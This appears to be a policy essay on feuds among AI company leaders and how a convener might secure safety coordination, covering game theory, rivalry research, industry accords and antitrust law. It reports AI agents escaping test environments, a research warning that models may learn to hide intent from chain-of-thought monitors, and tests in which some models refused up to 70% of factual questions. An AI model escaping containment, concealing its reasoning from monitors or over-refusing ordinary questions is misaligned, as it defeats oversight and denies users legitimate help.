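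The dispute became very public in early 2026. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement mocking ads in chatbots, which OpenAI was testing, and Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". At a summit in New Delhi in February, India's prime minister and technology leaders raised their joined hands for a photograph, but Amodei and Altman, who stood next to each other, touched elbows instead of holding hands.

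About a week later, the US defence department moved to blacklist Anthropic, which had refused its terms for military use, and OpenAI announced its own deal. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies", according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. The memo leaked on 4 March, and Amodei apologised for its tone the next day. Altman said of the dispute that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon the democratic process because they dislike whoever is in charge, as NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic* reports.

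Altman and Amodei can still agree on policy. In September Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. In October he criticised Anthropic again, this time for consulting religious leaders about its models.

### Amodei and Hassabis

Amodei gets on much better with Demis Hassabis. When they appeared together at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that if the race were only between the two of them, he was very confident they could work it out. Google and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, so competition alone doesn't make chief executives enemies.

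The comparison is imperfect, however. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so Hassabis's employer profits when Anthropic does well. Hassabis and Amodei have also never had to share control of a company, the issue in both of Altman's bitterest disputes.

### Distrust and spite

Hostility between leaders can damage an agreement in two ways. It can lower each leader's trust that the other will keep a promise. It can also make a leader willing to give something up to see the other lose, which economists call spite.

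In the two-company game, restraint made sense for a company only if it put the probability p that its rival would also show restraint at two-thirds or more. Distrust lowers p but doesn't change that threshold.

Spite lowers each of the company's payoffs (the first row of the table below) by a fraction s of what its rival gets. With s at 0.1, the company's leader would give up $1 billion to cost the rival $10 billion. Restraint is then worth 4 − 4s if the rival also holds back and −3s if the rival races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 − 2s if both race. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is on average at least as good as racing when p is at least (2 + s)/(3 − 3s).

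| Spite (s) | Both restrain | Only the rival races | Only the company races | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | −0.3 | 3 | 1.8 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | −0.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 3 | −0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 100% |

A company that races against a restrained rival loses 1 and makes the rival lose 4. If its leader is willing to lose 0.25 for each 1 the rival loses, the company must be certain that the rival will hold back before it does the same. If he is willing to lose more than that, the company will race whatever the rival does. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the market and the technology are the same.

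A little distrust and a little spite can also combine to wreck a deal that would survive either one alone. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will hold back. If a quarrel lowers that estimate to 70%, the company still holds back. If the quarrel instead adds spite of 0.1, the estimate the company needs in order to hold back rises to 78%, which 80% still meets. If the quarrel does both, the company races, because its estimate of 70% is now below the 78% it needs.

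One spiteful leader is enough to prevent coordination, and so is the suspicion that a leader is spiteful. Suppose Altman feels no spite but sees more than a one-in-three chance that Musk would race just to see OpenAI lose. Altman's confidence that Musk will hold back is then below the two-thirds he needs to hold back himself, so he races. This would happen even if he were entirely wrong about Musk.

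Goodwill lowers the confidence a leader needs. If he counts a fifth of the rival's gain as his own, so that s is −0.2, he needs only 50%. This is one reason to expect an agreement between Amodei and Hassabis to be easier than one between Altman and Musk.

Distrust and spite also need different remedies. Inspections can repair distrust because they give a leader evidence beyond the rival's word. They do much less about spite, since a leader with s above 0.25 would race even against a rival he knew to be honest. A larger shared gain helps with both. If mutual restraint were worth 5 to each company instead of 4, a leader with spite of 0.2 would need 69% confidence that the rival would hold back, instead of 92%. Nobody has measured s for any of these executives, and the payoffs are invented, so the thresholds only show how quickly modest spite could matter.

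### What research finds about rivals

In *The Psychology of Rivalry*, Gavin Kilduff, Hillary Elfenbein and Barry Staw (2010) asked student sportswriters at American universities how strongly their university's basketball team felt about each opponent. About half of the variation in the answers came from the particular pairing of teams rather than from either team's general character. Rivalry was stronger between teams that were near each other, were similar and had played many close games. Teams also defended better against stronger rivals, which Kilduff and colleagues took as a sign of effort. In a later study of amateur runners, Kilduff (2014) found that people ran about five seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race.

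OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description well. Both are based in San Francisco, sell similar products and recruit the same people. In 2023, Altman made much the same point about his falling-out with Musk, comparing it to feuds in "sects and religious orders" and arguing that people with nearly the same aims quarrel most bitterly (Fortune, 2023). *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, also suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without the rivalry between these two companies. If so, their rivalry speeds up the development that a pacing agreement would be meant to slow.

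People also cheat more against rivals. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Adam Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) combined several experiments with match records from Serie A, Italy's top football league. In the experiments, people facing a rival were more willing to deceive, use unethical negotiating tactics and misreport their own performance than people facing an ordinary competitor. Serie A players received more yellow and red cards in matches between rivals. A leader may therefore be right to expect a bitter rival to break a promise more readily than a stranger would.

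*The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict, which involves personal dislike, had a correlation of about −0.16 with group performance. Task conflict, which is disagreement about the substance of the work, had a correlation of about −0.01, or practically zero. The correlation for task conflict was more favourable in top management teams and where such disagreement was less mixed up with personal dislike.

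A correlation of −0.16 is small, and means that relationship conflict accounts for less than 3% of the differences in performance between groups. Some of that link may run the other way, since failing groups probably start to quarrel. A convener still has good reason to keep personal grievances out of a technical argument, but the finding doesn't suggest that dislike usually decides the result.

Friendship between competitors has stronger effects in the one industry where researchers have studied it closely. In *Friendships among Competitors in the Sydney Hotel Industry*, Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts (2000) compared hotel managers' friendships with each hotel's revenue per available room. Hotels whose managers had friends at competing hotels earned substantially more, and more still when those competitors were also friends with one another. Friends exchanged information, sent each other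 guests when their own hotels were full, and competed less fiercely.

That last benefit came partly at the guests' expense. Managers who are friends are less likely to undercut each other, and a guest has trouble getting one hotel to beat another's price when the managers talk. The friendship that would help Amodei and Hassabis keep a safety promise could just as easily help Google and Anthropic keep prices up. A convener should therefore want leaders who can work together but shouldn't try to make them friends.

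### Whether the companies' interests explain the quarrels

The executives may quarrel because their companies' interests clash. Musk owns a competitor that would gain if a court broke up OpenAI's business. Anthropic presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, according to the Wall Street Journal account, so attacks on OpenAI are also marketing. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* reports that some free-market enthusiasts consider such trash-talking good for the economy. If the conflict does come from competition, a convener who got Altman and Amodei to like each other would change very little.

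The history helps somewhat to separate the two explanations. Amodei and Altman fell out while both worked at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed, so competition for customers can't have started their quarrel. They were competing for power within the company, however, which a strict defender of the interests explanation could cite. In Musk's case, the timing fits either explanation. He fell out with the other founders over control in 2017 and 2018, but sued only after he had launched a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers used both explanations at the trial, arguing that he resented the company's success and wanted to damage a competitor.

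Altman's brief removal from OpenAI also tested whether the companies would come together without him. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and, before he returned a few days later, approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, as Reuters reported at the time. Dislike of Altman was evidently not the only thing keeping the companies apart, though a merger during a crisis is much more to ask than a safety agreement.

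Rival AI developers have worked together when both sides had enough to gain, despite their leaders' opinions of each other. Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, says in Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* that he senses Amodei has little or no respect for Musk's ethics, yet Anthropic agreed to rent computing from Musk's company. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, almost five years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

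Personal history probably explains why relations between OpenAI and Anthropic are so much worse than those between Google and Anthropic. Commercial interests explain much of the timing of the quarrels, such as those around an advertising campaign or a defence contract. Musk and Altman are the hardest pair to judge because their companies have no comparable deal to weigh against the lawsuits.

Future events could show more clearly whether personal conflict or company interests stand in the way. If a chief executive left and the successor took the same positions just as angrily, that would point to the company's interests. So would relations that warmed whenever two companies signed a profitable contract and cooled when it ended. If a leader refused a term from one competitor but accepted it from another that threatened the business equally, that would show the objection was personal.

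### How far the findings apply to chief executives

In sport, one side has to lose, so an athlete who wants a rival to fail wants only what winning already requires. An AI company that drags its rival into a race, however, may harm itself. Findings from sport could therefore overstate how far executives would go to make a rival fail. The basketball and football results also come from teams rather than individuals, and many of the experiments studied people who had very little at stake.

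The groups in de Wit and colleagues' analysis each worked inside one organisation, usually under a manager who could order people to cooperate. Nobody has that power over Musk and Altman, and rival executives can walk away, which members of a work group usually cannot do. Dislike may therefore harm talks between companies more than the average correlation suggests.

Boards, lawyers and investors can restrain chief executives from acting on a grudge when doing so would seriously harm the company. They restrain some executives more than others, and Musk has unusually strong control of his companies. The influence of personal feeling also depends on the stakes. It may decide who stands next to whom in a photograph but have almost no effect on a contract worth billions.

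AI leaders who are bitter rivals will therefore probably also try harder, trust each other less and be somewhat more willing to cheat, but the effects probably won't be the same size as in these studies. The hotel study is the closest match because it observed real managers of competing firms, but running a hotel in Sydney involves no risk of a catastrophe for the whole industry.

### Signs a convener can check

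A convener can gauge personal conflict indirectly, for example by checking whether safety staff at the rival companies still talk to each other. If they answer each other's messages and compare test results while their chief executives trade insults, the quarrel is confined to the top, and the staff can do most of the work of coordinating. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pass this test, since they are planning a standards body together. SpaceXAI is not part of that project and, as of 2024, did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so a convener would have to find out whether its staff have any regular contact with their counterparts at OpenAI.

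Deputies at rival companies can be silent for reasons other than their leaders' conflict. Lawyers often tell the staff of competing companies not to talk, and two safety teams may know very little about each other's work without any ill will. When asked in November 2026 whether Anthropic was developing AI safely, Altman answered "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Better information would help when companies know little about each other's work, but reconciliation between their leaders might not.

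Another sign is whether people still object when someone else makes the same proposal. In a Cold War experiment, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Of those told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44% of those told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. When the plan was attributed to unnamed policy analysts, the figure was 80%, so a neutral source removed most of the difference.

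McNeill claims that if Musk does something, Altman says, "I'll do the opposite". That is one outsider's impression, and Altman's support for Amodei's call in September shows that he can accept an idea from someone he has fought with for years. To check whether Altman is reacting to Musk, a convener could have a neutral expert present a clause that Altman rejected when Musk proposed it. If Altman's team objects again for the same reasons, the objection is probably about the clause. If the objection disappears, that suggests the conflict was behind it, and the change of presenter may also have solved the problem.

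Anyone who replaces a leader in talks must be neutral in the conflict. Sending Brockman instead of Altman to talks with Anthropic would not work, because Amodei's quarrel with Brockman is as old as his quarrel with Altman.

The most worrying sign is a party that rejects terms that would benefit it. In the model, a spiteful leader turns down a deal whenever his own gain is less than s times his rival's. With s at 0.2, he would refuse a gain of $1 billion if his rival stood to gain more than $5 billion. But a leader who refuses a deal may also just be bargaining for better terms, or have good reason to think that a stronger rival will take his customers later.

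A company's counter-offer helps show whether it is refusing a rule for commercial reasons or out of spite. Suppose SpaceXAI refused a testing rule that would reassure its own customers. If it asked for more time to comply or a cheaper test, it would be bargaining. If it offered to accept a more expensive test for itself if OpenAI's launches were delayed longer, the convener should ask what SpaceXAI would gain from the delay. If SpaceXAI could name customers it expected to win, the motive might still be commercial. If it couldn't, and it kept making such offers, spite would be the more likely explanation.

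## Choosing what to ask the companies to agree on

A convener who knows the companies' incentives and grudges still has to decide what to propose. Between March 2025 and December 2026, rival developers shared information, tested each other's models and signed a voluntary text on internal controls. They also discussed slowing down at length but did not agree to do it. This record is short, but it is the best available guide to what they will accept and what they will commit resources to.

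### Sharing information

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers to decide what rivals could tell one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members had joined the information-sharing agreement by June 2026, when the Forum's director testified to Congress (Meserole, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

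The agreement permits sharing but doesn't require it. By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous cyber and biological requests, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much members share.

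The best-documented use of the channel protects the companies' revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to train cheap models on the answers of expensive American ones, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials estimate that this copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. It is also a safety concern because a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. But the three companies would have wanted to stop the copying even without that concern, and they gave up little by helping one another.

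It is less clear whether members use the channel to share bad news about themselves. They may share information about "model autonomy", and in late May 2026 some OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet. Yet Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public admission. If a warning went through the Forum before then, it apparently didn't prompt that search.

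SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other frontier companies, which gives a convener a way to include SpaceXAI without asking Musk to join an organisation his rivals founded.

Companies can also endorse sharing and mutual help in terms that commit them to almost nothing. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They called on frontier developers to provide "significant funding" but named no amount, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026).

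### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. They published separate reports on 27 August, both called *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with simulated requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and invented more facts. They also resisted jailbreaks better than the two Claude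 models.

Each company had therefore let a close competitor publish faults in its products. The embarrassment was limited because both had released newer models by the time the reports came out. The companies also completed the exercise despite a commercial dispute. At the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, but promised to keep access open for safety evaluations, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025).

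Musk's September 2026 proposal would go further by having rivals test one another's models before release, but most later plans give that job to independent testers. Developers can accept an independent tester more easily because it has no competing product to improve with what it learns. But a rival's engineers may know better than anyone where to look for faults.

### A joint position on monitoring models' reasoning

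Rivals have also publicly agreed on a research question. In 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that people can read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, for signs that it intends to misbehave.

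They warned that developers could easily lose this ability. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless may teach it to hide what it is doing, and future models may not reason in words. The paper recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

The companies gave up nothing by signing the paper, and it bound none of them. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of its authors, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry's first limit on capabilities depend on whether developers can monitor their models. A shared research position can therefore give negotiators a term that people at several companies already understand and accept.

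### Three plans for a standards body

Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent testing before release and a body led by the United States that could set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains:

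- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

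Altman and Musk rarely praise one another, but The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point".

The agreement broke down when the government considered a similar plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump they feared it would give the leading AI companies too much power, and the plan was dropped, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in World Journal's *AI巨頭警示掀波 科技CEO白宮展團結背後暗交鋒*. Musk may have liked Hassabis's outline but objected to a body that three of his competitors would dominate. Either way, his public praise didn't reliably show what he would support.

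The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The planned body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

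The working group has considered leaders from both political camps, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It had not settled whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the government's testing centre. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. So far the project, which is not binding on anyone, has required little from its founders beyond staff time.

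### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Nvidia and all five frontier developers: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

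The accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could pass a much easier audit than another. But the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and in December they accepted dates for hiring auditors and adopting minimum controls.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

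While a small group settled the details in the Roosevelt Room, Huang and several others challenged Amodei over why he spoke in such extreme terms about AI's dangers. He replied that it was essential to tell the public the truth about the models and not play down the risks. The leaders later looked united when they posed with Trump outside the White House. This account comes from unnamed people cited by the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by World Journal.

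The quarrel did not stop anyone from signing, probably because the accord required so little. The quarrel was about Amodei's public statements, and nobody is reported to have objected to the audits themselves. Each company also implements the accord on its own. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The accord opens with much the same principle, and he welcomed it as "a significant positive step".

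An even broader text followed on 4 December, when King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended. The ten principles state that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. A company could endorse all ten without changing any of its releases. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape a future system of regulation.

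### Calls for a slower pace

The July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Zhao supported building tools for coordination even though Zuckerberg opposed coordination on standards. A convener may find him a more promising first contact at Meta than Zuckerberg.

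In September, the leaders began to call for a slower pace. On the 11th, Altman was asked why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan, and he answered, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The next day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

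The quick agreement is encouraging, but none of these endorsements committed a company to slower development. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction, with the rate of progress and other details still to be settled. Hassabis had also stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, so his support carried less weight than it would have a few months earlier.

More specific proposals came on 30 November, when Amodei and OpenAI published separate plans within hours of each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei considers self-regulation insufficient, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar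 la IA a las personas*.

Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree among themselves on standards limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

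They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures over time, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

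Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that they divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one company divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 50. If the first model's perplexity is 4, the second's is 16, although neither predicts the passage better. Companies could correct for this by measuring prediction per character on the same text. Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, which is a harder problem. OpenAI calculates its figures with private code, so outsiders can't check them.

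Amodei nevertheless welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common measure. A convener could therefore start with measurement, where the two companies are close, and leave until later the question of whether the law or the companies should set the limits.

A request for a complete pause would probably fail. Amodei writes in his November essay that he still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He does want to slow down, so he may support a waiting period between models.

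### Whether the proposals protect the leading companies

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that will keep competitors out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, as Axios notes, and start-ups mostly don't. If certification cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million.

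The usual reply is that the rules would cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most start-ups would never have to follow them. This is a good answer if someone independent decides which models count. Under the current plan, however, the Standards Authority would set the criteria, and its three founders would have an interest in which models were covered.

The critics also have interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies in the AI race, Meta releases some of its models openly, and the Future of Life Institute gave SpaceXAI a failing grade for safety. Self-interest on both sides doesn't settle whether the rules would make AI safer.

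The charge is more convincing against certification than against some limits on pace. A ceiling on capability stops the leading company first and gives the others time to catch up, but a limit on how much each company may improve in a year preserves the leader's advantage. Amodei's waiting period would apply first to whichever company had built a much more capable model, which at times would be Anthropic. A convener could answer some of the critics by proposing rules that bind the leaders first and by giving smaller developers a say in setting the thresholds.

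### Matching without agreement

A company can also act alone and hope its rivals will do the same. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The two companies did not need to negotiate a written agreement, and Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

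If one company restrains itself first and its rival can see it, the rival does best to match that restraint when the two-company game is a stag hunt, but not when it is a prisoner's dilemma.

How quickly the rival follows also matters, because in the stag hunt the first company to act gets 0 until its rival follows and 4 afterwards. If the rival takes a fraction d of the period to follow, the first company averages 4(1 − d), compared with the 2 it would get if both raced. The first company therefore gains by moving first only if its rival follows before half the period is over. Matching should work best for measures that rivals can see immediately and copy quickly, such as admitting evaluators or publishing test results.

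Amodei describes another way to encourage matching, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has reason to favor his own strategy, but his explanation is plausible for companies that compete for the same staff. The approach may work less well on a company whose recruits care about other things.

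Companies can match each other downwards too, as four of the five did when they dropped their bans on military use.

The biggest sacrifices in the record came from companies acting alone. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither was following an agreement, and nothing shows that one decision caused the other. OpenAI also had its own containment failures to deal with. It complained afterwards that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Acting alone doesn't solve that problem, because a company can see that a rival has announced a pause but can't easily see whether the rival is keeping to it.

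### Cooperation during the feuds

The companies have often cooperated while their leaders were fighting in public.

| Period | Cooperation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of each other's models | Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's general access to Claude |
| February to April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about model copying | Anthropic mocks OpenAI's advertising plans; Amodei's memo about Altman leaks |
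| May to July 2026 | Altman and Musk praise Hassabis's plan | Musk loses his case against OpenAI; xAI loses another |
| September 2026 | OpenAI promises to match Anthropic on evaluators; all five developers sign the accord | Huang and others challenge Amodei at the White House |
| October to November 2026 | Amodei welcomes OpenAI's proposed measure of capability | Altman calls Musk a "bully" and criticises Anthropic |

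These cases show that companies can cooperate while their leaders feud publicly, but not how much the feuds hinder cooperation. The leaders quarrelled in every period in the table, so there is no peaceful period to compare with. Some attempts at cooperation may also have failed in private and never become public, which would make the companies look more cooperative than they are.

The September surge in joint steps was probably a response to the Hugging Face attack and the public alarm that followed, so it is weak evidence of what the companies would do in a calmer year. Most of the steps also required little of the companies, so they don't show whether feuding companies would keep cooperating if it meant giving up a product launch.

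The record contains the least evidence about Musk and Altman. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and are planning a standards body together, but the accord is the only text in the table that Musk and Altman both signed, and they did so with the president as host. Their praise for the same proposals is even weaker evidence.

### Picking the first request

A sensible first request would require more than a statement of principles but less than delaying a product. For example, developers could promise to warn each other within a fixed number of days whenever one of their models escapes its test environment. Anthropic found its own incidents within three days of OpenAI's public disclosure, which shows the benefit of such warnings. A developer would have to admit an embarrassing failure, but it wouldn't have to reveal how it trains its models. SpaceXAI could take part without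 joining the Forum or the Standards Authority.

The companies could also agree on a minimum test that all their auditors would run. This would close the accord's largest gap, and every company has already promised to hire outside auditors. The companies would probably disagree more about this than about incident warnings, because a common test would show which of them was furthest behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic could begin by comparing perplexity on the same text and letting an outsider verify the results. Limits on pace are a poor place to start because the companies don't yet have a shared way to measure progress or check one another's claims. If they couldn't agree on the comparison, they would be very unlikely to agree on limiting their pace.

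## Keeping the talks within competition law

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, so a proposal that every company would accept can still be unlawful. Four of the five frontier developers are already defending a lawsuit over whether their leaders' calls for a slower pace amounted to an illegal agreement.

### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if nobody signed anything. But similar behavior by rivals does not by itself amount to an agreement.

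Agreements to fix prices or limit output are automatically illegal (illegal "per se"), so companies can't defend one by explaining why they made it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. For a pacing agreement, the choice between the two tests would decide the case, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

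How a court treats a restriction depends largely on whether it serves a larger joint project. Lawyers call restrictions that do "ancillary", and Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, uses this distinction to separate lawful AI collaborations from unlawful ones. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic spend six weeks jointly testing a model and agree not to release it until the tests are finished. The delay is part of the testing, so the rule of reason would probably apply. If they simply agree to release nothing for six months, the restriction serves no joint project, and a court may call it "naked" and rule it illegal automatically.

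Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It lists limits on production and technical development as examples. Companies can defend such an agreement if they prove that it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, even if American authorities have approved the agreement.

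The European defence could suit a pacing agreement slightly better than American law does. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors accept that companies may need an environmental or similar agreement because a company acting first and alone would lose business. This problem is very close to the one in the stag hunt. Nobody has tested whether the Commission would extend this reasoning to AI safety.

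### Where the four forms of cooperation fall

Sharing incident information carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (October 2026) explains that their statement covered technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or strategic plans. A warning that AI agents escaped through a flaw in a common network tool fits this description, unless it adds that the company is therefore moving its launch to March. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but also wanted companies to stay within the law on information sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust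 chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Joint testing usually falls under the rule of reason too. *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers it lawful. Testing before release is riskier than testing public models because the tester may learn a rival's product plans.

Common safety standards are lawful if competitors have a fair chance to meet them. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. A standard is therefore easier to defend when any developer can help write it and all face the same test.

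Agreements to limit the pace of development come closest to being automatically illegal, but their design matters. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an option between pausing alone, which involves no agreement, and signing a formal pact. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

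Felstead also identifies a conflict between making a pause work and making it lawful. Firm commitments, notices, inspections and penalties make rivals trust a pause more, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They claim a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

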